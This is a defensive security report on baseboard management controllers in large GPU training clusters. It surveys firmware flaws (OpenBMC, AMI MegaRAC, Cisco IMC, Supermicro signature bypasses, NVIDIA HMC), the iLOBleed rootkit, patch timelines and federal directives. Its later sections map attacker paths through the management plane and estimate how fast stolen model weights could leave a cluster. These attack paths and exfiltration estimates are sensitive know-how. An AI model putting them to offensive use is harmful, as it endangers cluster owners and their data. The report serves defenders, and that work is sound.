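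The internal sample is the better guide to a training cluster, whose BMCs should be on a private network, but it is an imperfect match. Runzero's customers have many older servers, and more than half of the HPE controllers whose Administrator hash Moore collected were iLO 4, an old generation. A new GPU cluster would have newer controllers with different firmware, much of it based on OpenBMC.

### OpenBMC and its fixes

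Vulners' *CVE-2021-39296* records that in OpenBMC 2.9, an attacker could use specially made IPMI messages to bypass authentication and take full control. Google's security researchers found the flaw in 2021. It was rated 10 out of 10 for severity, and the project fixed it in five code changes.

The 2026 study found another way to bypass the same login. Under certain conditions, OpenBMC checks the client's proof against a default key in its own code instead of the account's password. The code is public, so an attacker can read the key and log in as any user. Kerner reports that Supermicro's newest servers, NVIDIA's BlueField cards and machines at Intel, Google and other large operators all use OpenBMC, so one mistake in it can affect all of them.

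This is a concern for GPU clusters in particular because Moore's results include the BlueField-3. The cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs counted earlier would have about 50,000 BlueField-3 BMCs, twice as many as its host BMCs. Whether an attacker could use the flaw on a given card depends on its firmware version and whether it accepts IPMI over the network.

runZero lists eight affected families of products: OpenBMC, Supermicro IPMI, HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC, AMI MegaRAC, Raritan, H3C HDM and Fujitsu. It held back the technical details to give the makers time to prepare fixes, and Moore's company published the OpenBMC flaws on 15 September 2026. Kerner had described the flaws as largely unpatched in August, but makers may have released fixes since then.

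A fix in the OpenBMC project protects a cluster only after NVIDIA or Supermicro includes it in a firmware release for each affected product and the owner installs that release on every controller. The fix for the 2021 flaw went through this process, and the flaw's record links to a separate advisory from Intel. An owner should therefore ask each maker which firmware version contains the fix for each CVE number, since even a recent release may lack it.

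OOBscan can test whether an OpenBMC controller still accepts the default key. An owner can use it to check whether an update worked, even inside an isolated cluster once staff have carried the scanner in. It also automates several of the login bypasses, so an intruder on the management network would not have to work them out from scratch.

Old flaws can also remain after a maker has dealt with them. *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) describes a flaw in Lenovo's XCC2 firmware that the runZero project found during its search. The flaw let a user gain full control of the BMC's own operating system, and it already had a CVE number from 2024.

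## Other firmware flaws, lasting infections and known attacks

An attacker needed a BMC account with elevated privileges to exploit the Lenovo flaw CVE-2024-38508, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2024-38508 (GCVE-0-2024-38508)* (2024). Such an account can normally use only the functions that the firmware provides, but someone who can run commands on the underlying operating system can change those functions, including the one that reports the firmware version. Arawa's *CVE-2024-38508* (2024) lists an update from Lenovo and no workaround. Owners who installed that update in 2024 had nothing more to do when the runZero project wrote about the flaw in September 2026.

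Firmware flaws differ in which check fails and in what an attacker needs beforehand:

| Check that failed | Example | What the attacker needs first | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web login | CVE-2024-54085, AMI MegaRAC | A network path to the BMC | Server maker's update, 2025 |
| Password change | CVE-2026-20093, Cisco | A network path to the BMC | Cisco's update, 2026 |
| Limits on a logged-in user | CVE-2024-38508, Lenovo | A privileged BMC account | Lenovo's update, 2024 |
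| Barrier between host and BMC | CVE-2019-6260, ASPEED chips | Administrator rights on the host | BMC firmware that closes the bridges |
| Barrier between BMC and GPU board | CVE-2025-23337, NVIDIA | A BMC administrator's account | NVIDIA's update, 2025 |
| Signature on new firmware | CVE-2024-10237 and its successors, Supermicro | A BMC administrator's account | Supermicro's updates of January 2026 |

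An attacker with no authorized access can use a flaw in the web login to gain administrator privileges, then use a flaw in the signature check to install altered firmware.

### Web logins at AMI and Cisco

AMI writes MegaRAC, BMC firmware that many server makers adapt for their own machines. MegaRAC gave special trust to Redfish requests that the host sent over the network link inside the chassis. It identified these requests by an address in the header, the block of labelled text at the start of every web request. But the sender writes the header, so anyone who could reach the BMC's web service could claim to be the host. Eclypsium, the security company that found the flaw, describes the result in *A Historic First* as full administrative access with no credentials. AMI rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity.

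A safer design would judge a request's origin by the network interface it arrives on, since a remote sender can't choose that. AMI had fixed a similar flaw, CVE-2023-34329, in 2023. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reports that the earlier patch fixed the original problem. Eclypsium had not yet determined whether the new flaw came from an incomplete fix or from some other change.

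Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on a physical HPE Cray XD670, which HPE sells for AI and high-performance computing. It also confirmed the flaw on an Asus server in emulation and on an ASRock Rack device by reading the code. Many more products are affected. Gigabyte's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) lists fixed versions for four groups of its servers and motherboards, and NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, lists nine NetApp products.

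Lists of AMI's customers don't reliably show which servers have the flaw. SecurityWeek names Dell and NVIDIA among the companies that use AMI's BMC firmware in their products. But BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software* reports that Dell told customers its servers were safe because they use Dell's own iDRAC. An owner of NVIDIA systems would also have to check each model.

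Few of these controllers seem to be on the public internet. In its *July 2 Advisory*, Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 4,110 devices whose encryption certificates suggested they ran MegaRAC. It couldn't determine their firmware versions, so some may already have had the fix. An intruder on a cluster's management network could try the flaw on every BMC in reach, whether or not it had a public address. Eclypsium warns that an attacker could force servers into endless restarts that operators couldn't interrupt without going to the machines.

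The BMC in Cisco's servers, the Integrated Management Controller, mishandled requests to change passwords, so an attacker could set a new password for any account without logging in, then sign in with it. This attack might be easier to notice than one using the AMI flaw, because the real administrator's password would stop working, but an attacker could choose an account that nobody uses. Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* reports that Cisco fixed the flaw along with nine others, and that nobody was known to be exploiting any of them. Four of the others let a logged-in user take over the BMC's operating system, much like the Lenovo flaw.

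Many Cisco appliances are UCS servers with preinstalled software, so they have the same BMC and the same flaws. One is the Secure Firewall Management Center, which controls Cisco's firewalls. An inventory that lists it as a security product might omit its BMC. If the appliance manages the firewall at a cluster's boundary, an attacker who took over its BMC might be able to change the rules that isolate the cluster.

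### Memory bridges between the host and the BMC

An attacker who has broken into a host may be able to take over its BMC from there. One route is the KCS interface, but the BMC's software handles commands sent through it and can reject them. In January 2019, Stewart Smith, an engineer at IBM, published CVE-2019-6260, a flaw that let an attacker bypass that software.

ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 chips contain several bridges, circuits that connect the host's buses to the BMC's internal bus. Much of the firmware for these chips left bridges open, so software with administrator rights on the host could read and write the BMC's memory directly. It could copy passwords, change running programs or rewrite the flash that holds the firmware. It didn't need a BMC login, and unplugging the management cable would not have stopped it.

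BMC firmware can close or restrict the bridges when it starts, so each server maker had to release its own fix. Two servers with the same chip may therefore differ, and an owner can tell from the chip's model number only that a server might be vulnerable.

The attack requires administrator rights on a host. At an AI company that runs only its own jobs, an attacker would first have to break into a host to get them. A cloud provider that rents out whole servers is more exposed, because every customer already has those rights.

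### NVIDIA's study and its own controllers

The NVIDIA team that took over a host through its BMC studied firmware from AMI. The team had no source code and worked from a copy of the firmware. NVIDIA reports finding 18 vulnerabilities and developing nine working exploits.

One of the flaws was in the login code. The BMC copied what the client sent into a fixed-size space without checking that it would fit, and an attacker could use the overflow to run code on the BMC before logging in. Programmers have made this mistake for decades, so modern operating systems make it hard to exploit, with protections such as loading programs at unpredictable memory addresses and refusing to run code from memory meant for data. The BMC's firmware lacked these protections, and the team had little difficulty writing the exploit.

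The missing protections are probably more worrying than the number of flaws. AMI could patch the 18 the team reported, but without the protections, any similar mistake still in the code could also lead to a takeover. NVIDIA advises buyers to demand these protections from their suppliers. It also issued its own CVE numbers for the flaws in parallel with AMI so its customers could act sooner.

NVIDIA has had to fix its own controllers too. In March 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) described CVE-2024-0114, a flaw with a severity of 8.1 in systems with eight Hopper GPUs. It let a BMC administrator become an administrator of the HMC, the controller for the GPU board. Six months later, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced a fix for CVE-2025-23337. According to GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of flaws, this flaw gave BMC administrators the same access on the GB200, GB300 and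 B300, and an attacker could use it to run code on the HMC.

The barrier between the two controllers had thus failed on two generations of hardware. If an intruder had broken into an unpatched system, cleaning only the BMC might leave the intruder's code on the HMC.

More recent bulletins concern neighbouring parts. Cybersecurity Help's *Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks* (2026) describes a low-severity flaw in a B300 microcontroller, for which NVIDIA has released a patch. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) covers NVIDIA's switch software, including an update for the GB300 and high-severity flaws in Cumulus Linux, an operating system for Ethernet switches. Such flaws could expose BMCs wherever shared switches carry management traffic, as in NVIDIA's GB200 design.

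### Supermicro's three rounds of fixes

Before a BMC installs new firmware, it should verify the maker's digital signature. The signature covers a hash of the file, so any change to the signed parts should make the check fail. In Supermicro's firmware, the file listed the parts that the signature covered. The BMC trusted that list, so an attacker could prepare a doctored file that still passed the check.

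NVIDIA's team found this flaw, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how researchers at Binarly, a firmware security company, bypassed that fix (CVE-2025-7937) and found a similar flaw on other Supermicro boards (CVE-2025-6198). Supermicro disclosed both vulnerabilities in September 2025 and fixed them, but Binarly bypassed those fixes too. Supermicro released a third round of fixes in January 2026, for CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007.

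The third round appears to work. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) reviewed the new code for two motherboards, the X12STW-F and the X13SEM-F, and concluded that it blocked both the known attacks and downgrades to older, vulnerable firmware. He was concerned, however, that Supermicro still signs with the same keys, and that the new checks on the X13SEM-F run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an intruder with full control of the BMC might bypass them.

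The X13SEM-F also has a root of trust, but it checked only the small program that starts the BMC, not the rest of the operating system, so it didn't stop the doctored firmware in September 2025. An owner who sees "root of trust" on a data sheet should ask how much of the firmware it covers.

The Hacker News (2025) lists the two September 2025 flaws with scores of 6.6 and 6.4, both medium severity. These scores are reasonable for a single server, since the attacker needs administrative access first. But a team that patches strictly by score would fix these flaws late, even though they let an attacker turn a short break-in into a lasting one. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* also warns that someone could trick an administrator into installing a doctored file. This could happen even in an isolated cluster, since the attacker wouldn't need network access.

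Keeping up with the fixes takes a lot of work. From January 2025 to January 2026, Supermicro published five advisories about its BMC firmware, covering 12 flaws. Each affected only some boards, but an owner with a mixed fleet may have needed several rollouts in about a year.

### Infections that survive a reinstall

The BMC has its own flash storage, so malicious code there keeps running while an operator wipes the host's disks and reinstalls the operating system. The code can then use the BMC's ordinary features, such as virtual media and the remote console, to get back into the clean host. In 2019, Eclypsium showed that altered BMC firmware could remain on a cloud provider's rented server after one customer left and the next arrived.

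Reinstalling the BMC's firmware may not remove an intruder's code. An operator normally sends the new file to the BMC, which writes it to its own flash, so any intruder's code already running on the BMC handles the update.

iLOBleed, a piece of malware for HPE's iLO 4, took advantage of this. Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, reported it on 28 December 2021 after investigating several incidents since 2020. The malware added a module to the iLO's firmware and blocked any later upgrade. According to SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers*, it then displayed the usual success messages, wrote matching log entries and showed the version number that the upgrade should have installed. Staff who checked the version afterwards would have seen the right answer. Fleet software that reads the version back after an update could have accepted it too.

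The malware could be recognized by the web interface on an infected controller, which looked different from the genuine one, although Amnpardaz expected the attackers to correct this. The attackers used the malware to wipe the host's disks repeatedly. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* reports that they had hidden in the iLO to survive reinstallations of the operating system.

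HPE responded that it had fixed the underlying flaw, CVE-2017-12542, in 2017, and that the newer iLO 5 was not affected. A user posted this response on HPE's customer forum, in the thread *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), and someone who claimed to work for Amnpardaz objected to it there. This person wrote that installing the patch on an infected controller results only in a fake upgrade, and that an attacker can downgrade a clean controller to an older version, infect it and then upgrade it again. The iLO 5 had a setting to prevent such downgrades, but it was off by default.

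These positions are mostly compatible. HPE's patch closed the flaw on uninfected controllers that stayed on the new version, but it couldn't remove an existing infection. The positions conflict on one point. The poster also claimed to have seen attacks on fully patched servers, including the generation with iLO 5, but the thread contains no evidence for this.

The malware could arrive through the iLO's network port or from the host's operating system, so disconnecting the management cable would not have prevented an infection. Amnpardaz later released a free scanner for iLO firmware. The surest way to examine a suspect BMC is to read its flash chip with separate equipment, which avoids relying on the BMC's own software. This is practical for a few servers but very slow for a whole cluster. If each check took half an hour, for illustration, the 25,002 host BMCs counted earlier for the 100,000-GPU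 cluster would take 12,501 hours. Twenty technicians working eight hours a day would need about 78 days, and the model they were protecting would stay on unverified hardware during that time.

### What is known about real attacks

On 25 June 2025, CISA added the AMI flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the first BMC flaw listed there. CISA added it "based on evidence of active exploitation", which it requires for every entry. The listing is therefore good evidence that somebody used the flaw against a real target, but not that anyone attacked an AI company.

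CISA named neither the attacker nor any victim. BeyondMachines' *CISA warns that AMI MegaRAC vulnerability that enables server takeover* notes that there were no details of how attackers were using the flaw or on what scale. In March, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence of exploitation, and GCVE (2025) shows that CISA classed exploitation as active on 24 June. The attacks may therefore have begun only after the flaw was public, in which case the attackers could have worked from the published description. Eclypsium, which sells products that protect firmware, connects the listing with a growing interest in such devices among state-backed groups. That is plausible, but nobody has published evidence that such a group exploited this flaw.

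The catalogue is also incomplete. iLOBleed is the only BMC attack that anyone has described in detail, and HPE acknowledged in January 2022 that it exploited CVE-2017-12542. No BMC flaw entered the catalogue until three years later, so an owner who patched only listed flaws would have missed this one.

Very few attacks on BMCs are publicly known, possibly because attackers have easier ways into most companies. Victims may also fail to notice an infection, or blame something else for the damage, because security software runs on the host and can't inspect the BMC. Even the iLOBleed case rests mainly on the work of one company, which named no victims and could not identify the attacker. It seems reasonable to treat attacks on BMCs as proven but their frequency as unknown.

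The most famous and most disputed claim of an attack on server management hardware comes from *The Big Hack*, an October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek article by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley. It reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro motherboards during manufacture. Its unnamed sources said the chips connected to the BMC and had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

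Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. In December 2018, Supermicro announced that an outside investigations firm had tested its motherboards, including types it had sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version of the allegations in February 2021, which Supermicro again rejected.

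Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips, which is surprising if they were on boards at almost 30 companies. The claim should therefore not count as a known attack. The lack of a public sample doesn't prove that the story was entirely wrong, since intelligence agencies could have reasons to keep one secret. Such a chip is technically possible, but the flaws in Supermicro's signature check suggest that an attacker wouldn't need one. Altered firmware could give much the same control without tampering at a factory or adding a part that someone might find.

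### How one fix reached the servers

AMI's fix for CVE-2024-54085 shows why BMC patches arrive late. As with OpenBMC, the fix has to pass through each server maker, according to GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*. Makers have usually changed AMI's code to suit their boards, so they must merge the fix with those changes, test the result on each model and sign it.

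| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since AMI's fix |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | AMI releases the fix | 0 |
| 20 March | HPE releases an update for the Cray XD670 | 9 |
| 17 April | Lenovo releases its update | 37 |
| 25 April | Gigabyte publishes its list of fixed versions | 45 |
| 25 June | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | 106 |
| 16 July | Deadline for US federal civilian agencies | 127 |

Asus's updates are harder to date. Network World found that Asus's update files were dated from 12 to 28 March, but the updates for four motherboards seem to have appeared on the company's website only in April. A date on a firmware file may be the day the maker built it, some weeks before customers could get it.

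The flaw was public from 11 March, so attackers could read about it during the 37 days that owners of affected Lenovo servers waited for an update. Until then, those owners could only restrict who could reach the BMCs. Owners of the HPE server waited nine days, then had to test the update on a trial group, roll it out in batches and perhaps wait for a gap between training runs. If the trial took a week and the next planned stop was three weeks after that, the fix would have been running 37 days after AMI released it, even though HPE was among the fastest makers.

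MegaRAC 12.7 and 13.5 contain AMI's fix for the flaw, but Gigabyte's fixed versions for its older boards start at 12.61.12, 12.61.35 or 12.83.51, depending on the model. An owner who compared these numbers with AMI's could easily misjudge whether a board has the fix.

### Federal deadlines

CISA's directive BOD 22-01 required federal civilian agencies to fix flaws in the catalogue by a set date. They had three weeks to fix the AMI flaw, apply other protections, or stop using the product if no fix was available. Agencies had to report their progress, but according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, they faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

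On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced these rules with BOD 26-04, which ranks each flaw by four factors: whether the device is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate an attack, and how much control they would gain (CISA, 2026). CISA also says that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* gives the resulting deadlines as 3, 14 or 60 days, with the lowest-risk flaws left until the next scheduled upgrade.

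The AMI flaw scores high on the three factors that don't depend on the owner's network. It is in the catalogue, and CISA judged in the GCVE record that attackers can automate the attack and gain total control. A publicly exposed BMC with this flaw would presumably fall under the three-day deadline. A BMC on a private network might get a longer one. That makes sense for ranking thousands of flaws, but an attacker who gets into a management network with tens of thousands of BMCs has many targets.

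The directive doesn't cover an AI company's own cluster. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that the directive doesn't bind contractors directly either, although agencies must review their contracts and may add similar terms. But FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for government use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

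In certain cases, BOD 26-04 also requires agencies to check whether an attacker got into a device before it was patched. Owners of private clusters would benefit from applying this rule to BMCs, because iLOBleed showed that a BMC's own report that it has installed an update is weak evidence that it is clean.

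## How an attacker could move through the management plane, and what stops it

An attacker who wants to steal a model's weights or stop a training run will usually start somewhere easier than the target server's BMC, such as an office computer, a rented server or a second-hand network card. Moore sorts attackers by whether they are on the network, on the host, or on the bus that connects the server's components. An attacker who controls a management server or a BMC can then reach other systems.

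| Path | What the attacker needs | What they gain | Main controls | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another network to a BMC | A route to the BMC, and a login or a flaw | That BMC | Separate network, controlled entry point, IPMI off | Redfish flaws, misconfigured switches |
| Host to its BMC and on to others | Administrator rights on the host | The BMC and a place on the management network | Host interface off, one segment per device | Hardware bridges, the link to the management server |
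| Management server to the fleet | Control of the server or its stored logins | Every BMC it commands | Several servers, narrow accounts, second approval | Everything the server is allowed to do |
| Component to the BMC | A hostile part inside the server | Possibly code on the BMC | SPDM, careful purchasing | Genuine parts with flawed firmware |
| BMC into its host | Administrator control of the BMC | The boot process and, on some models, host memory | Keys tied to approved software, IOMMU | Shutdowns, and hosts that rely on the console being safe |

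### From another network to a BMC

An attacker on the office or production network needs a route to a BMC's address, then either a login or a flaw that gives access without one. Kerner reports that some of the devices affected by Moore's findings contain a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware and have a web login with no password.

NSA and CISA published joint guidance on this problem in June 2023. According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, the agencies recommend putting BMCs on a VLAN, letting only a short list of machines contact them, and giving them little or no internet access. If a BMC must download updates from the internet, the firewall should allow only that traffic, and only during the download. That same week, CISA ordered federal agencies to take exposed management interfaces off the internet or tighten access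 to them. The deadline was 14 days, according to Moore's slides.

A dedicated management port helps only if the shared path is disabled. Supermicro's *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* warns that unplugging the dedicated cable doesn't disable that path.

Staff still need a way in, and BTW Media recommends a VPN or a bastion, a hardened server that all administrators must pass through. The bastion can require a second proof of identity and record each session, and the firewall can then reject management traffic from every other machine. The remaining risk is that an intruder on an administrator's own computer could wait until the administrator signs in and then use the open session.

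Moore's first recommendation is to switch off IPMI over the network wherever the product allows it, which removes both the password hashes and the session flaws. Kerner adds that owners should enforce the change on the network as well as in the BMC's settings, which is sensible because a reset could turn IPMI back on. Where IPMI has to stay, Moore recommends a different username and password on each device, since an attacker needs a valid username to collect a hash.

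Moore also lists five serious flaws in Redfish and the web interfaces, one of which gives an attacker full control of the BMC's operating system without a login. In his public scan, 84,765 hosts answered Redfish requests, about twice as many as answered IPMI. Encryption is also often weak. On 13,669 hosts, the BMC proved its identity with a private key that anybody could extract from published firmware. An attacker in the right place on the network could use such a key to impersonate the BMC and collect an administrator's password. Owners can prevent this by installing their own certificates, which fleet software can do along with the first password change.

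### From a host to its BMC and on to others

An attacker with administrator rights on a host can send commands to its BMC without a login, through KCS or the manufacturer's equivalent. Perigaud, Gazet and Czarny (2019), in *Riding the lightning*, found that the host channel on HPE's iLO 4 accepted more than 100 commands and required no authentication by default. Some of these commands could create an administrator, read the factory password or start a firmware installation. They also found a flaw in the firmware check, which HPE fixed in 2018, and used it to install altered firmware from the host even when the owner had disabled the iLO. NSA and CISA accordingly advise owners to patch and protect unused BMCs as if someone might activate them later.

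The attacker mainly gains access to the management network. From there they can collect password hashes from other BMCs, try a shared password on them, or exploit a flaw that needs no login.

Moore's second recommendation is to disable the host channel. He also suggests preventing the host's operating system from loading the drivers that use it. An administrator can load those drivers again, so blocking them isn't enough, and the owner should turn the channel off in the BMC. Staff then lose some conveniences, such as setting a BMC's network address from the operating system. On older ASPEED chips, the memory bridges may still be open, and they bypass KCS.

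Dividing the management network can keep an intruder who has compromised one BMC from reaching the others. Moore recommends a separate VLAN for each device where the layout allows it, because any machine on a shared segment can reach flaws that require no login. In the 100,000-GPU cluster counted earlier, an intruder on an undivided management network could try 123,620 other addresses. Using one segment per rack reduces that number to 88, and using one per device leaves only the management servers within reach.

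Ordinary VLANs can't provide that many segments on one network, because a 12-bit VLAN label has only 4,094 usable values for 123,621 endpoints. The owner can reuse the same labels in each rack, or use VXLAN, whose 24-bit labels allow about 16.8 million segments. A simpler option is port isolation, a switch setting that stops devices on the same VLAN from exchanging traffic. Each BMC can then send traffic only towards the core of the network. The routers there need a rule that blocks traffic between BMCs in different racks, which they would otherwise forward.

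Segmentation probably matters more in a GPU cluster than in an ordinary company's network. runZero's internal sample included BMCs of many makes and ages, whereas a cluster bought in one order may have only a few firmware versions. A given flaw will therefore affect either very few of the cluster's BMCs or nearly all those of one type.

The connection between the management server and each BMC has to stay open so the server can send requests and receive replies. A hostile BMC could send malformed replies that exploit a bug in the server software that processes them. The owner should therefore treat replies from BMCs as untrusted input, although most people don't think of their own hardware that way.

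### From a management server to the whole fleet

Network segmentation doesn't protect against a compromised management server, because that server must be able to reach every BMC it manages. An attacker with control of the server, an operator's account or a copy of the stored BMC credentials can switch off machines, boot them into an unauthorized operating system and install firmware across the fleet.

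The management server's inventory also records which machine each BMC in the cluster controls, so an intruder on the server could go straight to the machines that store finished models. An outsider who finds a BMC often can't tell which machine it controls. runZero tried to match 87,735 controllers to their hosts and succeeded for only 2,758.

An owner can divide the cluster among several management servers with separate logins. Twenty servers would each control about 70 of the 1,389 racks and 1,250 of the 25,002 host BMCs. An intruder on one server could damage the firmware of at most 5% of the hosts, which would greatly reduce the repair work. Dividing the cluster wouldn't do much to prevent theft of the model, because the 5,000 GPUs under one server could easily hold a complete copy. It also wouldn't protect a training job that spans the whole cluster and stops when any part of it stops.

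Limiting each account's permissions helps against every attacker aim. The accounts that install firmware can stay disabled except during a planned rollout. Staff need to test what "read-only" monitoring accounts can do on their hardware. On some servers with AMD processors, Moore found commands that change power limits and slow the memory, and firmware from six makers assigns these commands to the User privilege level. If the BMC enforces that assignment, an attacker with a stolen monitoring login could slow a training run.

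BTW Media recommends monitoring BMC logins, configuration changes and firmware updates separately from the hosts. The BMCs should send these records to a server that the management server can't alter. Otherwise, an intruder on the management server could delete them.

Even with all these measures, the management server can still restart hosts and replace firmware, because its job requires it. Requiring a second person's approval limits large commands, and the receiving device's own checks protect its firmware.

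### From a hostile component to the BMC

The BMC queries each component on its management bus for a description, and the reply includes the length of the data that follows. Moore found code that relies on these lengths and can write past the end of the buffer. A hostile component might therefore be able to run its own code on the BMC. Moore reports a similar error in the code that handles firmware packages, which processes the lengths before checking the signature.

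The attacker needs a part inside the server, which could be counterfeit, second-hand, or a genuine card whose firmware they have altered. Moore cites the flawed code and the lack of authentication on the bus as evidence, but doesn't describe an actual attack by this route. A thief with no inside help would probably prefer another route.

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), another standard from DMTF, lets the BMC check components much as NVIDIA's attestation service checks GPUs. The component signs a nonce and its firmware measurements with a key that its maker has certified, and a verifier compares the measurements with reference values.

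A counterfeit without a valid key can't produce the signatures. The BMC then has to stop using the part, but the standard leaves that policy to the owner. A genuine card with an unpatched flaw will pass, because its firmware is what the maker released. Both ends must also support SPDM, and the code that handles its messages can have bugs.

The BMC shouldn't be the only device that checks the components' signatures, because an intruder who controls it could report that every component passed. A separate server can supply the nonce and check the signatures itself, while the BMC only relays the messages.

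### From a BMC into its host

During training, the model's weights are spread across the memory of many GPUs. They pass through host memory when a job loads or saves them, and complete copies sit in storage. The BMC doesn't hold the weights, so an intruder on it has to reach one of those places to get them.

Control of the boot process is the best-proven route, as NVIDIA's team showed with the remote console. But restarting the host ends the job, so the attacker loses the running system that had the weights in memory and has to get them from storage using the system they boot in its place. This is easy if the storage keys are on an unencrypted local disk. It is much harder if a key server releases the keys only to a host whose Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the motherboard, proves that the host started approved software. NSA warns that an attacker can use the BMC to disable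 the TPM, but a strict key server would refuse a host that can't supply this proof.

A restart also attracts attention, which Perigaud and colleagues gave as a reason to look for a quieter route through host memory. iLO 4, used in HPE's Gen8 and Gen9 servers, has such a route through direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write memory without involving the host's processor.

In *Using your BMC as a DMA device*, the French security company Synacktiv describes its experiment with altered iLO 4 firmware. The firmware read host memory at about one megabyte per second and inserted code into the running Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in 2 minutes 38 seconds. In the NotPetya experiment, described in *Defeating NotPetya from your iLO4*, Czarny, Gazet and colleagues read the key in only 0.28 seconds because they knew its location. They add that the newer iLO 5 uses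 the same hardware feature, but their experiment was on iLO 4.

Iooss (2019), in *iDRACKAR, integrated Dell Remote Access Controller's Kind Approach to the RAM*, examined Dell's iDRAC 8 and found no working route to the host's memory. Moore's slides incorrectly credit the study with showing such access. In the slides for his talk, Iooss thought a microcontroller on the PCIe bus could probably provide a route, but he didn't demonstrate it. He also expected much of his analysis not to apply to iDRAC 9.

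Moore describes a route to host memory on Supermicro boards with ASPEED chips. The attacker must change protective settings and restart the host, and Moore considers the route harder on H13 boards with the AST2600. Access to host memory is therefore proven on one older family of servers and plausible on others. None of these experiments used a current GPU server.

The main defence is the IOMMU, a circuit that checks each device's memory requests against a table set up by the operating system and rejects any that the table doesn't allow. It can stop a BMC from reading arbitrary memory if it is switched on and configured well. *Bypassing IOMMU Protection against I/O Attacks* describes a weakness in how Linux configured Intel's version. Moore adds that a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, may map the machines' memory in a way that leaves it open to the BMC. Operators of GPU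 clusters also sometimes relax the IOMMU so that network cards can exchange data directly with GPUs. An intruder who controls the start-up settings may switch the IOMMU off at the next restart.

Only some forms of memory encryption help. If the server encrypts all its memory with one key, the memory controller decrypts data for any device it serves, so this mainly protects against someone who removes the memory modules. Confidential computing, available on recent AMD and Intel server processors, gives each protected virtual machine its own key. An outside device that tries to read that machine's memory gets encrypted data or an error. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a matching mode that blocks outside reads of the GPU's memory.

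None of the experiments above read GPU memory. Moore's inventory of commands that reach from the BMC into the host covers processor registers, boot settings, crash data and small chips on PCIe devices, but not GPU memory. GPUs make memory available to other devices over PCIe, so a BMC that could issue its own PCIe requests might be able to read it, though this is still a hypothesis. An attack through the host's kernel needs fewer assumptions, because code inserted there has the same access to the GPUs as the operating system and could copy the weights through the normal driver.

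### How fast the weights could leave

An attacker who can read the weights still has to send them out. The times below are for one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, and they double for the two-terabyte model described earlier.

| Route | Speed | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| One management port | 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| Host memory, read through an iLO 4 | 1 MB/s | 11.6 days |
| One serial console | 115,200 bit/s | 2.2 years |
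| All 25,002 hosts' serial consoles together | 2.9 Gbit/s | 46 minutes |
| Two 100 Gbit/s links at the customer edge | 200 Gbit/s | 40 seconds |
| An exit limited to 1 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |

If all 25,002 hosts sent different parts of the model over the serial lines through their own BMCs at once, they would finish in under an hour. A single line would take about 2.8 years, up from 2.2 because most serial connections add two bits to each byte.

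The shared links limit how fast an attacker could steal data through many BMCs at once. Two hundred management ports running at full speed would fill the two links at the customer edge, so using more BMCs would not speed up the theft. An owner who restricts the exit to one megabit per second limits the whole cluster to that speed, however many BMCs the attacker controls. This is much easier to enforce than a limit on every BMC, provided there is only one exit.

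The iLO 4's low speed is less reassuring, because an attacker with that access would take the storage keys or insert a program in the kernel, and then use the host's own fast connections. Traffic leaving the production network therefore needs a limit as well.

### Roots of trust and attestation

An attacker can bypass a firmware signature check by replacing the code that performs it. On iLO 4, a small start-up program checked the kernel's signature and the kernel checked everything else, but nothing checked the start-up program. Perigaud and colleagues found that an attacker who could write to the flash could replace the start-up program and so disable all the later checks.

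A root of trust solves this by putting the first check in hardware that software can't change. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2018, requires a device to protect its firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any change that gets through, and recover a good version. Recovery matters in a large cluster because a firmware attack could otherwise mean visiting every server.

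AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA have worked together on Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that a chip designer can build into a processor, GPU or BMC chip. Caliptra measures the first firmware that runs, then signs the measurements with a key unique to the chip. Anyone can inspect the design, and chip makers don't each have to design their own.

Hardware checks can still fail. HPE added a root of trust to iLO 5, but *HPE iLO 5 security* (Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny, 2021) lists, among earlier work, a flaw that bypassed its secure boot. Some attacks leave the firmware unchanged. Moore found BMCs that accept an unsigned backup of their settings, and an altered backup could add a file that the BMC runs at every start. Resetting the BMC doesn't remove the file, and a root of trust that measures only firmware wouldn't detect it.

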